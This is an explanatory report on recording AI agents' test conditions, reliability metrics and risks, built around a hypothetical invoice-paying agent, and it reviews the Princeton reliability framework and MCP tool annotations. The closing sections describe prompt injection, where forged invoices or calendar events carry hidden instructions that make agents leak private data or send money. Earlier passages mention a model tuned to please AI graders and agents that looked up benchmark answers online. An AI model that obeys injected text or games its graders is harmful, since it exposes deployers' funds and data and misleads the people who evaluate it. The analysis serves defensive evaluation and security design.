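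Grading may be another reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one reviewer's impression, but if it is right, tests with automatic grading would tend to overrate the model, while human graders would notice its weaknesses.

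Epoch's tasks are no more like paying invoices than the benchmarks are, so the 17-point gap shouldn't lead Larkfield to pick Fable 5.2. The gap is better evidence that two models with the same general score can differ a lot on a particular employer's work. Larkfield would probably learn more from testing both models on 50 real invoices than from their places on the index.

### Formats for recording a test

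Several groups have proposed standard ways to write down the conditions of a test. Every Eval Ever is the closest to something an orchestrator could read. It is a file format and a public database for evaluation results, and each record has five blocks:

1. Source: who produced the result and where it came from. The field `evaluator_relationship` distinguishes a test by the model's developer from one by an independent party.
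2. Model: which model the evaluator tested and how they accessed it.
3. Configuration: settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the number of samples.
4. Results: each score, with its metric, its range, any measure of uncertainty, and whether a lower number is better.
5. Individual tasks: an optional file with the model's output on each task. For an agent, this can include every tool call.

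The fifth block would be especially useful to the furniture maker, who could look up which four invoices the agent got wrong. The fourth keeps readers from mistaking a good score for a bad one, or the reverse. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but bad on a coding test, where higher is better.

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Adoption is lower than these numbers suggest, because the project converts results from leaderboards, papers and software logs that other people wrote in 31 formats. Any details the original testers didn't record are still missing. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, averaging over the 31 formats. The model's name was always there, but the temperature and the output length limit appeared only 23% of the time. The service or platform running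 the model was missing or marked unknown in 98% of all rows.

The project accepts incomplete records so that it can include old results, and it keeps conflicting ones. For example, it stores two scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the testers used different evaluation software. This policy is good for an archive, but an orchestrator about to hand over a bank transfer should be stricter and treat a missing condition as a reason to discount the claim.

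STREAM is much more demanding. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it as a checklist for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, after consulting 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of the items would apply to any benchmark. The checklist has six groups:

- Threat relevance: what danger the test bears on, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
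- Test construction: the number and type of questions, how the graders worked, and how well they agreed with each other.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques the tester used to get the model's best performance.
- Performance: average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how humans did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible.
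- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what would prove the conclusion wrong, and any notable disagreement.

An invoice test could borrow the human baseline in particular. If the furniture maker's clerk gets 47 of the 50 invoices right, an agent's score of 46 looks quite good. STREAM's summary checklist has no separate items for the date or the evaluator, perhaps because a company's report usually makes both obvious, but a record kept separately from its report should include them. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a thorough description of a bad test could score well.

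It is harder to say how many companies follow the STREAM checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with it, but those reports predate STREAM. The comparison can therefore show where reporting fell short, but not whether STREAM has changed it.

Evaluation cards are a looser family of short summaries for human readers. The audit card described by McCaslin and colleagues records what computing resources and data the evaluators had and whether anyone reviewed their work. A buyer might read one before signing a contract, but the card would need fixed fields before an orchestrator could use it to filter candidate agents.

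### The invoice agent's result

Suppose Larkfield runs its agent once on each of 50 test invoices and the agent handles 46 correctly, a success rate of 92%. With so few invoices, luck could have moved that figure by several points in either direction, so the record should include an interval.

The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a success rate. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of invoices and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formula is:

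```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 50:

```
centre     = (0.92 + 0.0384) / 1.0768                = 0.890
half-width = 1.96 × √(0.001472 + 0.000384) / 1.0768  = 0.078
interval   = 0.890 ± 0.078                           = 0.812 to 0.968
```

The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%. If Larkfield repeated the test many times with new invoices, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the agent's true success rate.

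The textbook alternative, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for small tests with high scores. For an agent that rejected 48 of 50 forged invoices, it gives an upper limit of 101%. For one that rejected all 50, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 is more sensible, running from 93% to 100%.

Intervals also help an orchestrator avoid overinterpreting small differences. A competitor that succeeded on 43 of the same 50 invoices would have a rate of 86% and an interval of 74% to 93%. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two agents. If Larkfield had tested 500 invoices and succeeded on 460, the rate would still be 92%, but the interval would narrow to between 89% and 94%.

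The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the 50 invoices are a random sample of the kind the agent will process. If Larkfield picked clean, typed invoices, the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would do for a furniture maker whose timber suppliers write theirs by hand. Testing the agent once on each invoice also can't show whether it would get the same invoice right twice.

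With all nine conditions, Larkfield's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "skill": "pay-invoice",
  "agentVersion": "2.3.0",
  "model": "example-lab-model-4.1-2026-09-14",
  "scaffold": "larkfield-scaffold-2.3.0",
  "tools": ["accounting_lookup", "send_payment (practice account)"],
  "taskSet": {
    "name": "larkfield-supplier-invoices",
    "version": "1.2",
    "items": 50,
    "scope": "Typed PDF invoices in EUR or GBP, up to 5,000"
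  },
  "budget": { "maxCostEur": 0.40, "maxMinutes": 5 },
  "attemptsPerItem": 1,
  "scoring": "Payee, amount, currency and date all match the answer key",
  "result": {
    "successes": 46,
    "rate": 0.92,
    "interval95": [0.81, 0.97],
    "intervalMethod": "Wilson"
  },
  "testedOn": "2026-11-12",
  "evaluator": { "name": "Larkfield", "relationship": "first_party" }
}
```

The field names are invented, but the value `first_party` comes from Every Eval Ever. Larkfield could publish the entry as an A2A extension, or put it at a web address and link to it from the card.

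An orchestrator can filter on the currency, the payment limit and the lower end of the interval, provided that other developers use the same fields and a comparable task set. It can also detect some outdated results. If Larkfield releases version 2.4.0 and the entry still refers to 2.3.0, the 92% was measured on an older version of the agent. This check fails if Larkfield changes the model without changing the version number. The `first_party` value in `relationship` means that the company selling the agent also chose the invoices and marked the answers.

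## How to state how reliably it does it

Larkfield's agent got 46 of 50 invoices right, with one try at each. That figure is an average, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently.

Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. If each ran through a long test once, both would score about 80%.

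The furniture maker could tolerate the steady agent's failures. If they all involve two suppliers who write invoices by hand, a clerk can pay those two and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent might get any payment wrong, even to a supplier it paid correctly last month, so the clerk has to check every payment.

A tester can tell the two apart by running each task several times. One measure is outcome consistency, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task:

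```
outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent's *p* is 1 or 0 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent's *p* is 0.8 on every task, which gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the figure is only useful next to a success rate.

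### Counting repeated successes

Another measure, written pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* runs. Over four runs, that is 80% for the steady agent and 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for the erratic one. The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the *k* runs succeeds.

*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, estimates pass^k for a task that the agent solved *c* times in *n* trials:

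```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials out of *n*, so the formula gives the share of those picks in which every trial succeeded. For 8 successes in 10 trials, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. The formula is right on average, but with ten trials pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the result for a single task is mostly noise. Larkfield should keep *k* well below the number of trials or average over many invoices.

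*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets *k* equal to the number of runs and reports both the agent's ordinary success rate and the share of tasks it solved every time. To compare two settings, it applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes on each task. The test ranks the tasks by how much their counts changed and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses by more than chance. Larkfield could compare versions 2.3.0 and 2.4.0 this way. The counts for each invoice would also show whether a release had fixed six invoices and broken five others, even though the average would barely change.

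### The Princeton framework

The most developed set of reliability measures for agents is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. The paper divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These four were chosen because they recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. The framework has twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

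Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing each time under the same conditions. It has four metrics:

```
outcome        mean of (2p − 1)²
action mix     1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs
action order   1 − mean edit distance between pairs of runs (as a share of the longer run)
resources      exp(−mean of standard deviation / average, over cost, time, calls)
```

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two runs differ in how often they use each type of action. The edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. If the invoice agent looks up the supplier before reading the amount in one run and after it in another, the runs have the same mix of actions in a different order.

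Robustness is how well the agent copes when conditions change. The tester repeats the tasks under a disturbance and divides the new success rate by the normal one, capping the result at 1. There are three kinds of disturbance, each with its own metric. Fault tests make tools time out or return errors. Environment tests change the format of data, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a field. Prompt tests reword the instruction, using typos and abbreviations as real users do.

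Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each task the tester asks the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100, then compares the answers with the results:

```
calibration      1 − mean gap between confidence and success rate, over bands of confidence
discrimination   share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence
Brier score      1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)²
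```

For the Brier score, confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the results are. A language model reads the log of each task, flags violations, and grades their severity:

```
compliance    share of tasks with no violation
harm          1 − mean severity over tasks with a violation
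safety        1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)
```

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a very high average.

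The same objection applies to the safety score, which is itself an average. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model scored 0.96 for safety on a test of airline customer service. But its compliance score was 0.936 and its harm score was 0.40, which means that it broke a rule on about 6% of tasks and that the average severity of those violations was 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. A record should list the compliance and harm scores separately.

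Even outcome consistency is hard to standardise. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an early version of the formula gave a task 0 unless every run had the same result. Over five runs, the erratic agent would average about 0.33 under that formula and 0.49 under the corrected one. Both differ from 0.36 because five runs will sometimes agree by luck. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the old formula, and it also takes the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the published paper doesn't. A record therefore needs to give the exact formula and the number of runs, or its figures won't be comparable with anyone else's.

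### An agent's confidence in its own work

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, and the furniture maker needs discrimination more. Suppose Larkfield's agent reports 92% confidence for each of the 50 invoices and gets 46 right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help decide which payments to check. Now suppose it reports 99% for the 46 it gets right and 40% for the four it gets wrong. Its calibration falls slightly, to 0.96, because 40% was too high for invoices it always got wrong. But a clerk who checks everything below 90% would catch all four mistakes.

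Real agents' confidence scores are often poor at separating successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination, the ability to make that separation, had not improved consistently. On the airline test, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying which tasks they had got right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On a test of general research tasks, most models could identify their failures to some extent.

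The Princeton test asks the agent how confident it is after it has finished, when an invoice agent would already have sent the money. Larkfield would have to ask before the agent calls the banking tool, and measure that answer instead. If the agent's confidence is low, it can pause the A2A task and ask for approval.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

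Each agent did every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the testers set the temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. They also wrote five rewordings of each task and gave every tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault.

These are the tracker's averages over both benchmarks for six of the models:

| Model | Released | Success rate | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
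|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
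| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The main finding is that reliability rose less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5 scored the same on consistency as Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from two years earlier that failed most of its tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

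Most agents handled faults and format changes well, but some did worse when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone selling an agent that pays invoices.

Results also varied a lot between benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. A general reliability score for the model inside Larkfield's agent would therefore be a poor guide to how consistently the agent pays invoices.

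### How much the results can support

The difference between the improvements in accuracy and reliability looks larger than it is, because reliability started higher. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.69 for reliability while failing five tasks in six, so later models could gain at most 0.31 in reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved about half of that possible gain, compared with about three-quarters of the possible gain in success rate.

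Predictability also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score exactly equal to its success rate. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google suggests that something like this happens in practice. On the corrected τ-bench tasks, four Gemini models had success rates of 82%, 81%, 72% and 59%, and predictability scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.60. Much of the rise in overall reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy. If so, the case that reliability is lagging is stronger than the overall score suggests, and the consistency figures are the best evidence for it.

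A high fault robustness score doesn't show that an agent copes well with a long outage, such as a bank connection that is down all morning. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. With the stated recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that reaches the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do. They used one scaffold per benchmark, and another could produce a quite different profile. Running agents at zero temperature may make them look more repeatable than they are in normal use. Beyond those limits, 26 airline tasks is a small sample, and the results stop in May 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

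The tests had faults too. On GAIA, the scaffold had left the answers where agents could find them, and some agents looked them up online. The team fixed both problems for the final results. The faulty τ-bench tasks made agents look overconfident, because an agent that solved a task correctly could still be marked wrong. Larkfield would have the same problem if its answer key had the wrong amount for an invoice.

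A deeper objection is that reliability might stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, an article about the February 2026 preprint. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability became irrelevant, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They admit that a straight-line projection would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They say this is a guess about future progress, but an agent that succeeds on 92% of invoices is still well below the accuracy at which reliability would stop mattering.

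Reliability engineers define reliability differently, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about an AI system needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They would add recoverability and governability to Princeton's four dimensions.

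Rabanser and colleagues reply that the classical definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because nobody can list all the tasks a general agent will meet or agree on what counts as a failure. That seems right for an agent that browses the whole web, but it is much less of a problem for an agent with one job. Larkfield's capability entry already specifies what counts as a correct payment and which invoices it covers. Larkfield can therefore report wrong payments per thousand invoices, which a finance director will understand more easily than a consistency score.

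### Which measures belong in a record

A single reliability score is a bad basis for choosing an agent. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an overall reliability of 0.70 and a robustness of 0.98, although its success rate is 20.5%. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent that fails most tasks can score well by continuing to fail them. An orchestrator that accepted any agent with an overall reliability above 0.65 would accept this one.

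The equal weights are also debatable. Rabanser and colleagues call them a default and suggest that users adjust them, since a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping every metric separate. This is better for a record, because the furniture maker can apply its own weights to the separate metrics but can't recover them from an average. The paper also recommends that testers set minimum acceptable results before running any tests, so that a developer can't choose the pass mark after seeing the score.

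The profile's list of metrics overlaps heavily with Princeton's. It adds a few suited to an agent with access to money, such as how often the agent attempted a prohibited action, how often a safeguard blocked it, and how long the agent took to return to a safe state after an error. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent metrics, also uses the Princeton equations, so developers may be moving toward a common vocabulary.

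Some of these measures suit a public record better than others. Larkfield can run repeated tests once for all its customers, but it can't reproduce each customer's accounting system or staff:

| Measure | What Larkfield can publish | What the furniture maker has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success | Share of a fixed set of invoices paid correctly in every run | The same test on its own suppliers' invoices |
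| Fault robustness | Success rate when the banking tool times out | Faults specific to its own bank connection |
| Environment robustness | Success rate with common format changes | Whether the agent copes with its own accounting software |
| Prompt robustness | Success rate with reworded requests | Requests as its own staff write them |
| Confidence | Error rates above and below a stated threshold | Where to set the threshold for its own mix of invoices |
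| Cost | Typical and high cost per invoice | Little, unless its invoices are unusually long |
| Compliance | Violations of rules that apply to all customers | Violations of its own approval rules |

Stated confidence is especially likely to be inaccurate when one company uses an agent that another tested. If the furniture maker receives more difficult invoices than Larkfield tested, a stated confidence of 95% may correspond to a much lower success rate. For reasons like this, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise every deployer to build evaluations from its own data.

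A public record can omit the measures of action mix and action order. An A2A agent is opaque to its client, so the orchestrator couldn't use or check them. An auditor with access to the agent's logs might still want both, because an agent whose steps vary from run to run is harder to inspect.

### How quickly the figures expire

A reliability figure describes one combination of model, scaffold and tools. Pan and colleagues argue that the evidence behind it stays valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged. A developer who changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow should retest whatever the change affects.

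The tracker gives an idea of how much a new model can change. GPT-5.5 came out a little over four months after GPT-5.2. The scores below, from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart for GPT-5.5, cover the same 26 tasks:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
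| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

The success rate and the confidence measures changed most, while outcome consistency changed little. The old consistency figure still isn't safe to keep, because two models can be equally consistent and fail on different tasks. A clerk who knows which invoices the old model got wrong would have to learn the new model's errors from scratch.

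A newer model can also be worse on the measure that a customer depends on. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the success rate on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance. If the furniture maker had told its clerk to check only low-confidence payments, then after a change like this the agent would make fewer mistakes overall, but its confidence would be a much poorer guide to which payments were wrong.

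An expiry rule should therefore depend mainly on changes to the agent. A record's figures would lapse as soon as Larkfield changed the model, the scaffold or a tool. A final date is still useful, because a lab can update a hosted model without announcing it, and the bank or the suppliers can change their formats. No study here establishes the right interval, but three months seems reasonable for an agent on a rented model, given how often labs release new ones.

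### The invoice agent's reliability entry

Suppose Larkfield runs its agent five times on each of the same 50 invoices, for 250 runs in total. The agent gets 43 invoices right every time and two wrong every time. It gets each of the remaining five right in three of its five runs. That makes 230 correct runs, a success rate of 92%, as before. The outcome consistency is (45 × 1 + 5 × 0.04) / 50, or 0.90.

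The more useful figure is the share of invoices that the agent got right every time, which was 43 out of 50, or 86%, with a Wilson interval of 74% to 93%. Larkfield should calculate intervals from the 50 invoices, not the 250 runs, because five runs on one invoice show little about how the agent handles others. Treating the runs as 250 separate invoices would give the 92% success rate an interval of 88% to 95%, which overstates the test's precision.

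Larkfield also repeats the 250 runs under three disturbances, and publishes the results in this entry:

```json
{
  "skill": "pay-invoice",
  "agentVersion": "2.3.0",
  "model": "example-lab-model-4.1-2026-09-14",
  "taskSet": "larkfield-supplier-invoices 1.2",
  "runsPerInvoice": 5,
  "repeatedSuccess": {
    "alwaysRight": 43,
    "sometimesRight": 5,
    "neverRight": 2,
    "alwaysRightRate": 0.86,
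    "interval95": [0.74, 0.93]
  },
  "outcomeConsistency": { "value": 0.90, "formula": "mean((2p-1)^2)" },
  "knownFailures": ["Invoices that run onto a second page"],
  "successRate": {
    "normal": 0.92,
    "bankingToolTimeouts": 0.88,
    "renamedAccountingFields": 0.90,
    "rewordedRequests": 0.86
  },
  "duplicatePaymentsAfterTimeout": 0,
  "confidence": {
    "askedBeforePayment": true,
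    "threshold": 0.90,
    "atOrAbove": { "runs": 210, "wrong": 4 },
    "below": { "runs": 40, "wrong": 16 }
  },
  "costEur": { "median": 0.18, "percentile95": 0.37 },
  "testedOn": "2026-11-26",
  "expires": {
    "onChangeOf": ["model", "scaffold", "tools"],
    "noLaterThan": "2027-02-26"
  },
  "evaluator": { "name": "Larkfield", "relationship": "first_party" }
}
```

The field for duplicate payments is there because a robustness ratio can miss the worst response to a timeout. If the banking tool sends a payment but times out before confirming it, an agent that tries again will pay the supplier twice. Finding no duplicates in this test is encouraging but doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

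The raw success rates are more useful than Princeton's ratios because anyone can calculate the ratios from them. The confidence counts are also easier to act on than a discrimination score. If the furniture maker has 1,000 similar invoices a month and sends every payment below 90% confidence to a clerk, the clerk will check about 160. The agent will pay the other 840 on its own and get about 16 wrong, compared with about 80 if nobody checked any. The entry would be the same whether those wrong payments were €40 or €4,000 each.

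## How to state what could go wrong

The cost of a wrong payment depends partly on Larkfield's agent and partly on the company that uses it. It helps to separate four things that people often lump together as "risk":

- Hazard: the damage the agent could do with its tools if every check failed. Larkfield's agent can send up to 5,000 at a time to any bank account, with no limit on the number of payments, and bank transfers are hard to reverse.
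- Permission: what the deployer has allowed the agent to touch, such as one inbox and one bank account.
- Safeguards: whatever could stop a mistake from doing damage, such as a clerk's approval or a bank's daily limit.
- Risk: how likely a loss is in one particular deployment, and how large it would be.

Suppose a hotel chain buys the same agent as the furniture maker:

| | Furniture maker | Hotel chain |
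|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Up to 5,000 per payment, any payee | The same |
| Permission | A separate account holding at most €20,000 | The main account, holding €2 million |
| Safeguards | A clerk checks low-confidence payments | Nobody checks |
| Who can send it invoices | 30 known suppliers | Anyone who finds the address on its website |

Four fraudulent transfers would empty the furniture maker's account. The hotel chain could lose a hundred times as much, and strangers can reach its agent more easily.

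Ordinary mistakes would also cost the companies different amounts. If each company pays 1,000 invoices a month like the ones in Larkfield's test, at an average of €400, the 16 wrong payments that get past the furniture maker's clerk would be worth €6,400, and the hotel chain's 80 would be worth €32,000. Actual losses would be smaller, because Larkfield's test also counts a payment on the wrong date as wrong, and some recipients would return the money.

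Larkfield knows none of this when it publishes its record. It can state the hazard, the permissions the agent needs and the safeguards it built in. Writing "risk: low" would be a claim about customers it doesn't know, and an orchestrator should ignore that rating.

### The four MCP hints

MCP's tool annotations are the closest thing to a standard vocabulary for hazard. They arrived in the March 2025 version of the protocol. In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol's maintainers list four yes-or-no hints and a client behaviour that each one makes possible:

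| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

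The defaults are the most cautious values, so a client should treat a tool with no annotations as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But annotations are optional, many servers omit them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

For the banking tool behind Larkfield's agent, the accurate values are the same as the defaults. A client that applies the defaults properly therefore can't distinguish a tool that sends €5,000 from a weather lookup whose developer omitted the annotations. The hints can show that a tool is safer than the default, but not that it is especially dangerous.

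`destructiveHint` also fits payments poorly. A transfer adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a developer could set the hint to false in good faith. The furniture maker needs to know whether it can get the money back, and no hint covers that. `idempotentHint` is more useful here, because a value of false means the client should not retry a payment after a timeout.

The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs, because "outside" could mean outside the company's network or outside one laptop. The maintainers suggest treating anything that counts as external for the tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

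### What an untrusted hint is worth

The designers of MCP disagreed about whether the hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the hints would be very useful if clients could trust them, but questioned how a client could use a hint it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

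The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post describes the protocol's rules for annotations as a compromise. MCP calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust hints by default, but a client can rely on them more if it has reason to trust the server. For example, a company that runs its own servers can let `readOnlyHint` switch off confirmation prompts, but someone who has installed an unfamiliar server from the internet shouldn't.

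With defaults this cautious, the compromise is close to Hosmer's position. A client that ignores an unknown server's hints assumes the worst case, so trusting those hints can only make it less careful. Someone running a malicious server has a strong reason to claim falsely that a tool only reads data, while server operators have little reason to claim falsely that a tool is destructive.

The weak point is deciding which servers to trust. According to Model Context Protocol's maintainers, most clients trust all user-installed servers equally. Those clients give an untrustworthy server the same trust as the company's own. The maintainers recommend getting real guarantees from other safeguards, such as network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach).

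The same asymmetry could apply to agent records. An orchestrator can usually accept an admission such as "this agent can move money" from an unknown developer. It should require evidence for "this agent can't move money", and it should treat a blank field as the worst case.

### What became of the five proposals

Five proposals for further annotations or closely related features were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps when they ran MCP in production. Another would have added a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each have added one hint (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` or `trustedHint`).

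MCP had adopted none of the five proposals by late November. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), for the July release, includes no new tool annotation, and the protocol's index of proposals lists none of the five as accepted or final.

An interest group formed to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, lists the two broad proposals as drafts under discussion but omits the three single-hint proposals. The group can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally require a working group to sponsor a proposal, although an interest group can start one. The maintainers close a proposal as dormant if it goes 180 days without a sponsor, but its authors can revive it later.

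The next release is due on 30 March 2027 and seems unlikely to include any of the five. Model Context Protocol's November roadmap doesn't list safety annotations among its priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard. The only annotations the roadmap mentions are labels for the audience and priority of content, which the maintainers may drop because few developers use them.

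Adopting the proposals wouldn't have settled the argument about trust, because the new claims would still come from the server. The extra fields would let an operator describe a server more fully, but a dishonest operator could also use them to make more false claims.

### Why risk doesn't add up tool by tool

Some tools that are fairly safe alone are dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Language models follow instructions in text but can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker hid in an email or a web page. An attacker who controls one piece of text that the agent reads can therefore tell it to collect private data and send it out.

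Researchers have demonstrated this by putting instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, which an agent read through an MCP calendar server. The attack was powerful because the agent also had a tool for running code on the user's computer. The calendar tool's developer couldn't have described this risk in the tool's record, because they didn't know what else the user had connected.

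Suppose Larkfield's next version, 2.4.0, adds a tool that emails suppliers to tell them they have been paid:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accounting lookup | Yes | No | No |
| Payment notice by email | No | No | Yes |

The email tool is probably the least alarming of the three, but it completes the trifecta. A forged invoice could now contain hidden instructions for the agent to look up what the furniture maker pays each supplier and include the list in a payment notice.

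Removing the email tool wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Larkfield's agent returns its result to the orchestrator, which might have its own email tool or pass the result to another agent that has one. An orchestrator that uses three agents, each with one part of the trifecta, combines all three parts. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. An attacker could then use malicious text in any one of them to extract data from all the others.

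Data can also become sensitive when combined. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an agent that collects a name, a location and a schedule from separate sources. Each might be harmless, but together they reveal where to find someone and when.

A record can still help by stating which parts of the trifecta an agent has. The orchestrator, or whoever runs it, can then combine what the records state. One rule would be to treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and then require a person to approve anything that sends data out. This limits what hidden instructions can achieve, though it doesn't make the model better at resisting them.

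The trifecta covers stealing data, but stealing money requires less. An attacker needs only a forged invoice and an agent with a payment tool, even if the agent can't see private data. An invoice agent's record therefore needs to state separately that the agent can move money.

### Autonomy levels and approval points

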